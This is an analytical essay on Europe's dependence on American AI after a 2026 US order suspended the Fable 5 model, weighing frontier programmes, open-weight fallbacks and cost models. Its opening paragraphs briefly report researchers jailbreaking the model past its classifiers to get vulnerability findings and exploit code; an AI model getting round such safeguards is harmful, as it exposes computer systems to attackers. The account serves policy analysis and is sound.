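Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. The model is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners that defend computer systems. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. A jailbreak is a technique for getting round such safeguards.

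The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. If Anthropic is right, the order kept foreigners from an ability they could get from China. The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check its findings.

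The government may also have had other motives. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) calls it plausible that officials used export controls to take Fable 5 off the market for everyone. Anthropic had recently clashed with the Pentagon, and President Trump called the company "radical left" and "woke" in a social media post, according to The National (2026). This does not prove that the security concern was a pretext.

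Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The partners were American organisations. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and quick warnings of serious jailbreaks.

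The order affected Americans as well as foreigners, much as blurring GPS had done. But unlike the operators of GPS, an AI company has an account for each customer and could learn to sort customers by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), told developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. If developers introduce these controls, they could obey the next order without losing their American customers. Denying access would then do less harm to the United States, and it could choose whom to cut off, as with SWIFT.

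The suspension probably did little economic damage. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AI Frontiers rates as comparable to Fable 5, remained on sale abroad, and few European public services relied on American models. Only 20 per cent of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, according to Eurostat figures in Huxiu's *造，还是投降？欧洲的AI路在何方？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site. The share was 42 per cent in Denmark and about 5 per cent in Romania. A cut-off will do more harm once more companies rely on these models, and switching to another American supplier will not help if the US government restricts them all.

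### European reactions

European governments asked for access to American AI and promised to depend on it less. The European Commission's spokesman said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and urged quick adoption of measures to reduce dependence on foreign technology (Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026)). France's AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told the radio station RTL that the suspension would help Europe reduce that dependence (RTL's *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026)).

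The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, met in the French town of Évian that week. Newsday (2026) reported that President Emmanuel Macron welcomed America's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called its response "strictly nationalist". He promised more money for French AI. He also appealed to American self-interest, arguing that nobody would buy American AI if it might be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said he hoped for close coordination with Washington and that Europe had to catch up.

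The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" (countries or companies) access to advanced American models. The EU had got access to an earlier Mythos model about two months after the first American organisations, so such a scheme would have helped Europeans defend their computer systems. But access would still have depended on the American government's trust, so the scheme would have made Europe less likely to be denied access without giving it an alternative if it was.

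Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, thought Europe was better off without models that posed such cybersecurity risks. But attackers elsewhere may have similar models, and defenders need such models to find security flaws before attackers do.

In *Dependence Day?* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council described the episode as a step towards making such cut-offs normal. It noted that in October 2019 the American company Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after an order from President Trump. But it thought ordinary digital services, such as office software and cloud storage, were unlikely to be cut off on a large scale or for long.

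### The layers of dependence

A company that uses AI depends on several suppliers but may have a contract with only one of them. The table shows the main layers.

| Layer | What it does | Who controls it | Effect of a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Carry out the calculations | Mainly Nvidia, an American designer; TSMC makes its chips in Taiwan, using Dutch machines | Installed chips keep working, but expansion stops |
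| Data centres | House, power and cool the chips | Their owners, local governments and electricity companies | The service moves elsewhere or stops |
| Cloud | Rents out computing power | Mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google | The service stops at once |
| Model | Produces the answers | Mainly American and Chinese developers | A hosted model stops at once; a downloaded one keeps running |
| Application | Turns the model into a product, such as a legal assistant | Many companies, including European ones | Customers have to switch products |

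The service works only if every layer does. If *n* layers are open to denial, and pᵢ is the yearly chance of denial at layer *i*, the chance of losing the service in a year is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

provided that the risks are independent. Suppose a German firm buys an American application that runs an American model in an American company's cloud on American chips, and each of the four has a 2 per cent chance of denial. The total risk is 7.8 per cent. Replacing the model with a European one lowers it only to 5.9 per cent. In reality the risks are linked, because one government has authority over all four suppliers and could restrict several at once. In that case replacing a single layer would help even less.

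European application makers are exposed in this way. Legora, a Swedish company that sells AI for lawyers, runs entirely on models it buys from others and was raising money at a valuation of $8.5 billion, according to Huxiu. Its founder, Max Junestrand, conceded that getting the newest models later than Americans do is a competitive disadvantage.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let western European countries buy advanced American chips freely but limited sales to much of eastern Europe. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. Imported chips, like the C919's imported engines, give a foreign government some control over production, but a chip shortage affects new capacity first, because a data centre that already has its chips can run for years.

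Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a firm can run the model on its own machines, where the developer can't switch it off. The firm still needs chips, though, and can't count on getting the next version.

### Europe's programmes

Six months before the American order, Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, announced the clearest attempt to create new frontier developers. Its *Leapfrogging Our Way to European Sovereignty in AI* (2025) describes a €125 million competition for ten teams. SPRIND opened applications for the main competition in May 2026, with funding to begin in July. Each team gets computing power and technical help for 24 months. In autumn 2028 SPRIND will choose up to three winners, which it hopes will each be ready to raise €1 billion.

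Divided equally, the money comes to €12.5 million a team. That would not pay for a frontier model of the present kind, and SPRIND says it wants to bypass the current race with new types of model and cheaper training. The plan depends on finding such a method, because otherwise the winners will face steeply higher costs. *Frontier AI initiative*, by the European think tank CFG, cites an estimate that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models from 2027, and says that development costs multiply by 3.5 each year. If $1 billion were enough at the start of 2027, two years of such growth would bring the cost to about $12 billion, far more than the €1 billion each winner is supposed to raise.

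The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge offers computing time instead of a large grant. According to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), one project gets up to 2.5 per cent of the capacity of EuroHPC, Europe's network of public supercomputers, for a year. It must train an open model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. The Commission wants the model to outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks. Applications closed in April, and in June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. Its model is to work in all 24 official EU languages, according to Dutch IT Channel's *EUROPA-consortium wint AI-miljoenenproject*.

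A rough calculation shows how much computing this is. JUPITER in Germany, one of the 12 supercomputers that EuroHPC JU (2026) says it has bought, has about 24,000 Nvidia processors. Suppose that the whole network equals 40,000 of them. The winner's share is then 1,000. If each does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a year's work comes to

1,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ calculations

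The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Developers have since learned to get much better models from the same amount of computing, so Domyn's model should easily beat GPT-4. Unless the consortium adds a lot of its own computing power, the model probably can't outperform the best models of 2026, except perhaps on narrow tasks or in the smaller European languages. JUPITER's processors are also American, so the project reduces dependence on American models but not on American chips.

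A third programme, the European Frontier AI Initiative, is supposed to be a public-private research organisation backed by France, Germany and the Commission. Its founders promised to launch it in the first quarter of 2026 and make it the world's best-funded non-profit organisation of its kind. CFG, which supports the plan, does not state its budget. The organisation would focus on reliable models and pass promising work to companies once private investors were ready to fund it.

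Europe already has one well-known model developer, the French company Mistral, founded in 2023. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France*, Mistral comes up most often in European talk of AI independence, though critics outside France consider one company too little for a whole continent to rely on. Huxiu reports that Mistral's latest funding round valued it at €21 billion. But its models are no longer close to the best. Jonas Geiping, an AI researcher in Tübingen, said that Mistral had "fallen far behind" over the previous two years. The Science Media Center published his remark with other researchers' statements after the American order, and The Decoder summarised them.

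For comparison, by May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month through 2029 to rent computing power, according to AI Frontiers. That is $15 billion a year for capacity at one cluster, on top of what Anthropic pays its other suppliers. The table shows how long each European sum would cover that contract, assuming a euro is worth $1.15.

| European sum | Amount | Time it would pay for |
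|---|---|---|
| German–Dutch competition in AI chip design | €40 million | 1 day |
| SPRIND's frontier AI competition | €125 million | 3½ days |
| Funding round planned for each SPRIND winner | €1 billion | 4 weeks |
| Mistral's entire market value | €21 billion | 19 months |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Europeans, because Anthropic uses much of its computing power to serve paying customers, and SPRIND's teams have no paying customers yet. High spending also doesn't guarantee a leading model. Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and its models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic. But Europe's public programmes are currently too small to close the gap, however well they choose their teams.

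Geiping said that Europe lacked large data centres and enough electricity, as well as money. The EU plans to build "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training models, and has expanded EuroHPC's mandate to include them. AI Frontiers reports that the EU has since scaled down the plans and repeatedly delayed a law meant to encourage European cloud and AI companies. According to Huxiu, Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, warned in September that Europe's shortage of data centres could grow more than sixfold within ten years.

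SPRIND and a new Dutch agency, NADI, announced their €40 million competition in September. According to *Germany and the Netherlands put €40M into using AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), they want to use AI to cut the time needed to design an AI chip from years to weeks. Faster design would help European firms make specialised chips, but they would still need a factory to produce them, and the most advanced factories are in Asia.

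The European Commission seems unsure how much to invest in frontier models. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in September that Europe could gain enormously from AI without developing frontier technology. Three months earlier, the Commission had picked Domyn to develop such technology.

### China and Russia

American developers don't offer their best models in China, and in October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines needed to make them. Chinese companies therefore had to build their own models, with fewer and weaker chips than their American competitors had.

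They have done well in spite of this. In June 2026, AI Frontiers described the best open models, most of them Chinese, as "only months behind". Anthropic's finding about Kimi K2.7 is consistent with that description but adds little evidence for it, since much weaker American models passed part of the same test. A lag of a few months matters little for translation or customer service, but it may matter a great deal in cybersecurity, where an attacker with the newer model can find flaws that a defender's model misses.

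Many leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba with Qwen, Zhipu with GLM and Moonshot with Kimi, publish their models' weights. This lets them gain users abroad without owning data centres there, and foreign customers don't have to send their data to China, but it brings in less money than selling access.

Chips are the weakest part of China's AI industry. Its main alternative to Nvidia's chips is Huawei's Ascend series. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis compared Huawei's largest system, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips, with an Nvidia system of 72 chips. Each Huawei chip had about a third of the computing power of an Nvidia chip. With more than five times as many chips, Huawei's system had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's, but it used almost four times as much electricity. China can accept the higher electricity use more easily than most countries because it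 has a plentiful supply.

It is harder for China to make enough chips. Jeffrey Kessler, an American official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. By then, the xAI cluster from which Anthropic now rents had about that many Nvidia chips. Kessler's department was responsible for the export controls, so he had reason to stress that they were working. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Huawei may fall far short of that plan, as COMAC has of its delivery targets.

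American policy on selling chips to China has wavered. In April 2025 the government stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules, but it reversed the decision in July. According to AI Frontiers, one reason was Nvidia's dependence on the Chinese market. In December Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the much stronger H200. Meanwhile, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. Imported chips would have helped Chinese model developers straight away, but buying them meant fewer orders for Huawei.

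Russia is much further behind. The state-controlled bank Sberbank trains its own GigaChat models and has published the weights of some. Western countries have barred sales of advanced chips to Russia since 2022, so its developers rely on older stock and on chips bought through third countries. Some have saved computing power by starting from Chinese models. T-Bank, a large private bank, built T-Pro by further training Alibaba's Qwen. At the end of 2024, President Vladimir Putin told his government and Sberbank to cooperate with China on AI. Russia has reduced its dependence on America partly by depending on China, as it has in payments.

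### European users of Chinese models

Some European companies are also turning to Chinese models. The best-documented example is Ecosia, a search engine based in Berlin. According to a commentary in Huxiu, it replaced Mistral's models with Qwen, GLM and Kimi, running on European servers, and halved its costs. The commentary gives no further figures, and there is little other evidence of a wider move. AI Frontiers writes that AI users often prefer cheaper Chinese models to American ones but doesn't name any of these users.

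Ecosia stopped using Mistral, a European supplier, so its switch did not reduce dependence on America. By Ecosia's numbers, a company that stayed with Mistral for the sake of independence would pay twice as much.

China has less power over Ecosia than the United States had over Fable 5's users, because nobody in Beijing can switch off a model that runs on a server in Europe. But the Chinese developers could stop publishing new versions or change the licence for them, and Ecosia's model would then fall further behind each month. The EU might also restrict Chinese models in sensitive industries. Matthias Hein, a computer scientist in Tübingen, warned in the Science Media Center's collection that nobody should count on companies to keep releasing open-weight models, and thought Europe needed several developers of its own.

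## Which lessons carry over to AI

Europe could try to create its own frontier AI developer the way it created Airbus. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposed that Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and others combine their AI programmes in one "Public AI Company". It would build frontier models and sell access to them, competing with the American and Chinese leaders.

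### The "Airbus for AI" proposal

Tan and colleagues think these countries together have enough money and talent, but waste much of it by competing for funds, customers and prestige. There is evidence of this waste in Europe, which had 35 national language models by December 2026, none of them competitive (Kostanic, 2026, *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive*).

Each country would put forward one organisation, which could be a company such as France's Mistral or a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN. Together they would handle pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. This would follow Felix Kracht's rule for the A300, to do each job only once. They would also share computing power and sell under one brand. Each organisation would then adapt the model to its own language and run it in its own data centres, much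 as national airlines fly the aircraft that Airbus builds.

Tan and colleagues want to start small, with two laboratories and a team of ten working for three months and using about 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), at a cost of some $150,000. Those GPU-hours are equivalent to 46 chips running day and night. If each chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, the total is about 1.4 × 10²³, less than 1 per cent of the estimate for GPT-4. The team could adapt an existing open model and look for customers, as proposed, but could not train a frontier model.

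Unlike Airbus, the company would have no permanent national quotas for the work. It would also have milestones and a plan for closing down if it missed them. Airbus itself would probably have failed such a test in 1976, when it was building one aircraft every two months and hardly selling any. Its governments kept paying, and Eastern's order came two years later.

Tan and colleagues concede that AI differs from the aircraft industry of the 1960s. Nobody could copy a Boeing 707, whereas a newcomer to AI can download an open-weight model and build on it. Aircraft makers sold expensive, durable goods to a few airlines, many of them close to governments, while AI companies sell metered access to hundreds of millions of people and update the product constantly.

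### Assumptions that have failed since 2025

The proposal relied on a gap in the market. Tan and colleagues wrote that speculative funding for training frontier models had begun to shrink and that most private companies were giving up pre-training. The leading companies have since spent far more. Anthropic's contract with xAI alone costs $1.25 billion a month.

The cost figures are just as out of date. Tan and colleagues put the price of a leading frontier model at $2 billion, an amount that would now cover about seven weeks of Anthropic's contract. They were also encouraged by $18 billion of public commitments to AI infrastructure across the G7 countries, which would cover a little over 14 months. Much of Anthropic's computing power serves customers, so the comparison overstates the cost of training. Even so, the paper's claim that a consortium would "immediately become a global contender"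 is no longer believable.

They described OpenAI as dominant, with Anthropic and Google behind it. By June 2026 Anthropic had a model at least comparable to OpenAI's best, so a newcomer would face several strong competitors. The best open models, which the company was to use at first, now come mostly from China. Its first product might therefore be a Chinese model under a European brand, unless it settled for a weaker model.

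The paper rated imported private models as offering a country no sovereignty at all, and the American order of June 2026 bore out that warning.

A co-author of a proposal for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, said in a reader's comment on Silicon Continent that they had moved away from the idea of a publicly funded rival to the frontier companies. CFG's *AI preparedness* still recommends such an institution, with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India as possible partners.

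### Time to catch up

Airbus could enter the market late because airliner designs change slowly. When the A320 appeared, Boeing had been building the competing 737 for two decades. AI developers release new models every few months, so a model that took as long to deliver as the A300 would be obsolete by the time it was released.

In May 2026 Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, told French lawmakers that the next 24 months would decide whether Europe kept a meaningful share of the value AI creates, according to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*. Mensch has a company to finance, so the deadline may be partly a sales pitch. Among the earlier projects, only SPFS, Russia's bank messaging network, went from decision to lasting service within 24 months.

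The EU's seven-year budgets suit satellites better than AI models. Negotiators are now settling the budget for 2028 to 2034, and *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), The54's open letter from 59 founders and scientists, warns that whatever the budget leaves out "will not exist before 2035".

Galileo is the closest precedent for building a rival to American AI, because GPS improved while Europe was still planning its own system. But after the United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, GPS changed slowly enough for Galileo to match it 16 years later. AI developers can't count on American models improving that slowly.

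A latecomer can save a great deal by accepting a lag. Suppose the cost of training a frontier model rises by a factor *g* each year, while better methods cut the cost of reaching any given level of ability by a factor *h*. If a frontier model costs *C* today, a model that is *k* years behind costs

C ÷ (g × h)ᵏ

CFG cites an estimate of 3.5 for *g*. If *h* is 3, which is only a guess, a model one year behind the frontier costs about a tenth as much as a frontier model, and a model two years behind costs less than a hundredth. If a frontier model costs $12 billion, the older models would cost about $1.1 billion and $110 million. The formula leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the cost of serving users, and the developer has to pay again every year to keep the lag from growing.

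### Capital that wears out quickly

Klepper estimates that European governments gave Airbus $11 billion to $12 billion or more over two decades. Even though prices have more than doubled since then, that equals only about two years of payments under Anthropic's contract with xAI in today's money. Airbus also sold the A300 for decades after paying to develop it, whereas an AI developer has to earn back its costs before the next generation of models arrives.

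GLONASS is a better guide to this problem, because its short-lived satellites needed constant replacement and the system collapsed when the money ran out. Tan and colleagues suggest that a public AI utility should write off its investments over two or three years. In July 2026 the European Commission offered €10 billion of public money towards up to seven large AI data centres (The National, *Don't be a spectator*, 2026). Written off over three years, that comes to €3.3 billion a year, compared with about €1.3 billion a year for Galileo and EGNOS.

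A shortage of hardware does less harm to a national AI project than it did to GLONASS. A constellation with only seven of its 24 satellites working is almost useless for navigation, but a country with a third of the chips it wanted can still train a smaller model or serve fewer people.

### Whether good enough will do

A navigation system can be useful without being the most accurate available. A driver whose position is accurate to five metres instead of two still finds the street. Less capable systems are also good enough for translation, customer service and document summaries, which older or smaller AI models already do well.

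Huxiu divides the AI market into an everyday tier, like water and electricity, and a strategic tier that includes cyber defence, scientific discovery and the armed forces. The comparison with navigation fails in the strategic tier because a defender's model becomes less useful once attackers have a better one, whereas a Galileo receiver works just as well when a foreign satellite system is more accurate.

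People disagree about how far a country would fall behind if it relied on open models. The co-author who commented on Silicon Continent thought Chinese open models were falling further behind, citing an American government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro from May 2026. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, writes that open models have significantly narrowed the gap. The two claims may concern different models and tests. Either could be true without changing the decision for everyday work, because a model that was recently the best is good enough.

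### Running two systems at once

A company can buy from several AI suppliers, just as a phone uses GPS and Galileo together. It can also change models without its customers' agreement, so the network effect that protects SWIFT is much weaker in AI. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral-Chef*, advises companies to put a layer of software between their products and the model, to keep instructions and tests independent of any supplier, and to name a replacement in advance.

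The second satellite signal is free, though, and a receiver combines it with the first automatically. A second model costs money to run and test, and it may respond differently to the same instructions. Switching also gets harder as companies integrate AI more deeply. Caffarra, a competition economist, describes models that would read a manufacturer's designs, prices, contracts and correspondence. Replacing such a model would be more like replacing an airline's fleet than adding a satellite signal.

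### Holding the product locally

A model that runs only on its developer's servers leaves customers as exposed as banks on SWIFT, because the supplier can disconnect them within days or hours. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it after the developer cuts off contact, much as Russian airlines kept flying their Airbuses and Boeings after the manufacturers stopped supporting them.

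Unlike an old airliner, which still carries passengers as well as it did when new, an old AI model falls further behind attackers and competitors. Customers also have no say over the next version. Cornelißen notes that the makers of two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, can change the licence conditions for later versions. Mistral announced its Large 4 model on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month. Three weeks later it had published neither the weights nor a licence, so European customers were waiting even though the supplier was European.

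### Foreign inputs

Europe depends on American chips much as COMAC depends on American engines, although a ban on chip exports to Europe would not stop its existing data centres from running.

China got its engine supplies back partly because it controlled rare earths. Europe has something comparable in the Dutch machines that TSMC uses to make advanced chips. Threatening to withhold them would be riskier for Europe than the rare-earth restrictions were for China. The machines contain American parts, which gives Washington some control over them, and Europe would be threatening an ally it relies on for defence. TSMC could also keep using the machines it already owns, so a ban would take effect slowly.

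### Governments as buyers

State airlines take almost every C919 that COMAC builds, and the Chinese government required BeiDou in lorries and coaches. AI has too many kinds of customer for governments to guarantee demand in this way. Tan and colleagues conclude that states will have to help on the supply side, with computing power, researchers and models. Cornelißen disagrees and considers purchasing the most powerful tool, because a public contract that names one product or has no exit terms commits the government to a supplier for years.

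A European government could require its offices to use a European model, much as Russia required its Mir card for public wages and pensions. But Mir handled only about a quarter of card payments until its American rivals left Russia. A weak AI model would also hurt employees more than Mir hurt Russians, who could buy groceries with it as easily as with a Visa card. Airbus also struggled to find buyers at first, and even government-backed airlines ordered few A300s.

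### The argument over building or buying

Europeans have argued about these choices throughout 2026. The scenario *Europe 2031* appeared on 11 June, the day before the American order. In it, a European official cannot persuade her superiors to invest in AI while the EU declines and almost breaks up. Caudron's *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* summarises the scenario's remedy as making Europe the best place to build data centres, with special zones, lighter regulation and guaranteed access to American models.

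The scenario is fiction, but its best argument applies no matter who makes the models, because Europe needs chips and electricity to run even an open model. Caudron replies that American companies' guarantees are worthless because the companies remain subject to American law wherever their data centres are. The June order supports him, because Anthropic had to cut off paying customers regardless of what it had promised them. His objection is weaker against data centres that European companies own and run.

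Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, favours spreading AI through the economy. In 2025 she called European AI crucial for independence (heise online, *Resilience 2.0*). In September 2026 she said that "we do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to gain the most from it (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*). The Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists health, transport, food, manufacturing, defence and space as the sectors to start with.

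The economic case for this is good. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, published the argument that Europe should concentrate on using frontier models in industry, because competitors copy them too quickly for anyone to lead for long. If that is right, Europe can leave others to pay for the research. But wider use also raises *L*, the term for the loss from a cut-off in the insurance inequality, so Europe will need a fallback more than it does now if it follows von der Leyen's advice.

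Mensch answered in October with an essay called "Build or surrender". He wrote that European companies already pay American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year because Europe left the internet's platforms to others. He also warned that Europe would get the "leftovers" if it built only applications (Constantin 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, agreed. He pointed out that some of the money software companies used to pay engineers now goes to AI models, and without European models that money goes abroad.

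Mensch's strongest point is that the owner of an AI model can raise its price, restrict its uses or withdraw it, whereas nobody owns the open standards the internet runs on. A state needs to be able to inspect and change the systems it relies on, and to be sure it will keep access to them. He thinks open models only partly meet this need, because "dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence".

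Max Junestrand, whose company Legora builds legal software on models it buys from others, called a competitive European frontier laboratory very unrealistic, according to Guancha (2026), a Chinese news site. Both men are arguing for their own businesses. Cornelißen adds that for a company in Cologne, a model from Paris is still someone else's model, though under a more familiar legal system. The €260 billion also covers cloud services and software of every kind, so it is a poor guide to what a European model would save.

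Huxiu defends Mistral with the example of Galileo. Having its own satellites let Europe refuse American terms, and by the same reasoning a European model could hold down American prices even if it were second-best. This would work only if customers saw it as a real substitute. Ecosia switched from Mistral to Chinese models and halved its costs, which suggests that Chinese developers already put much of the pressure on prices. A European model would also offer protection against both countries, but few customers seem willing to pay for that themselves.

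Vincent Sitzmann, a researcher at MIT, replied to Mensch that frontier laboratories train young researchers and produce new companies, and that robotics needs the same infrastructure as language models. Economists made a similar argument for Airbus. This argument about skills is more persuasive than the trade figures, because a country that has never trained a large model would struggle to start during an emergency.

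### Bargaining with factories

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks American allies could use their industries as bargaining power. He told 80,000 Hours that he wants supply chains to span the alliance, with "middle powers" and the United States each doing what they are good at, though he sees many forces working against this. In his essay "Alliance Engine", which Caffarra quotes in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), Leicht proposes that allies supply factories and industrial data while American companies supply models, so that each side would lose by breaking the bargain.

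Leicht considers the A300 a good precedent. American suppliers provided about a third of its value, which gave members of Congress a reason not to block it. Caffarra objects that profits go to whoever has the better alternative. Once a factory runs on one company's model, the manufacturer can't easily switch, and no contract can foresee everything. She compares the manufacturer to the online shops and app makers that built businesses on American platforms and then had to accept worse terms.

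Clayton and colleagues' model of coercion supports her view. In the model, a leader can demand as much from a firm as the firm would lose without the leader's service. That loss is greater when the firm has integrated the service deeply, especially if it has forgotten how to work without it. Airbus was safer because it could have replaced its American engines with ones from Rolls-Royce.

Caffarra goes too far when she says contracts almost never hold in the long run. The joint venture between General Electric and Safran, which both have valuable technology, has lasted about fifty years. Leicht's bargain could work if European manufacturers kept a tested alternative, but then Europe would have to pay for it as well.

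### Leaving the race or choosing where to compete

Caudron wants Europe to stop competing to build the most powerful model and concentrate on useful ones. He compares a frontier model to a Ferrari, which doesn't help someone planning transport for Paris. He is right that most office work doesn't need the best model. His claim that no superpower could use AI as a weapon without bringing down the world order is much weaker. The United States withheld engines from China and threatened foreign banks without causing such a collapse, and it cut off access to two AI models for more than two weeks.

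Bradford (2026), in *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective*, calls complete technological sovereignty an illusion and looks for a third way between it and submission to the United States. Selective sovereignty has worked before. Airbus designed its own aircraft but bought American engines, and Europe built its own navigation satellites while phones kept using GPS. In AI, it is hard to choose which parts to make independent, because one government can restrict the chips, the cloud and the model together.

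Lawfare has discussed a related idea called "AI latency". The term comes from nuclear strategy, where a latent power has no bomb but could build one quickly. In the AI version, Europe would keep the people, chips and institutions needed to produce a good-enough model if it lost access to the best ones.

### Three weeks or three years

Suppose American AI is worth €40 billion a year to a European country, which at first buys everything from one supplier. Losing it for three weeks would cost €2.3 billion, and losing it for three years €120 billion. The government is considering three plans:

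- Contracts with several American suppliers cost €0.1 billion a year and save 95 per cent of the value if only one supplier drops out.
- An open-weight fallback costs €0.5 billion a year for staff, testing and reserve chips. It saves 60 per cent of the value at first, then 50 and 40 per cent in the second and third years as the models age.
- A frontier project costs €10 billion a year. Once it has a working model, it saves 90 per cent, then 80 and 70 per cent as chips run short.

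Suppose also that each year there is a 20 per cent chance of losing one supplier for three weeks, a 5 per cent chance of losing all of them for three weeks, and a 1 per cent chance of losing all of them for three years. All these numbers are invented. The table gives the results in billions of euros.

| Plan | Yearly cost | Loss: one supplier, three weeks | Loss: all suppliers, three weeks | Loss: all suppliers, three years | Expected yearly saving |
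|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 120 | 0 |
| Several suppliers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 120 | 0.44 |
| Open-weight fallback | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 60 | 0.95 |
| Frontier project | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 24 | 1.48 |

The contracts are cheap and would have been enough in June 2026, when OpenAI's models stayed on sale, but they are useless if Washington restricts every American supplier. A country that already has them would still gain €0.67 billion a year from the fallback, which is more than the fallback costs. Nearly all of that gain comes from the small chance of a three-year cut-off.

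As insurance, the frontier project is poor value. It costs €9.5 billion a year more than the fallback and reduces expected losses by only about €0.5 billion more. The extra cost would be justified only if the chance of a three-year cut-off were at least about 26 per cent a year. China, which American developers do not serve, is in roughly that position, but Europe is not. A European government would have to justify most of the spending by exports, skills or military uses, and the project would provide no protection until it had produced a model.

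The fallback is also less certain than the table suggests. It would become outdated faster if Chinese developers stopped publishing new models, and it would save less if companies could download open models themselves in a crisis. In a three-year cut-off, however, the country would have time to train its own model. By the earlier formula, a model one year behind the frontier costs about a tenth as much as a frontier model, provided the country already has the chips and people who know how to use them.
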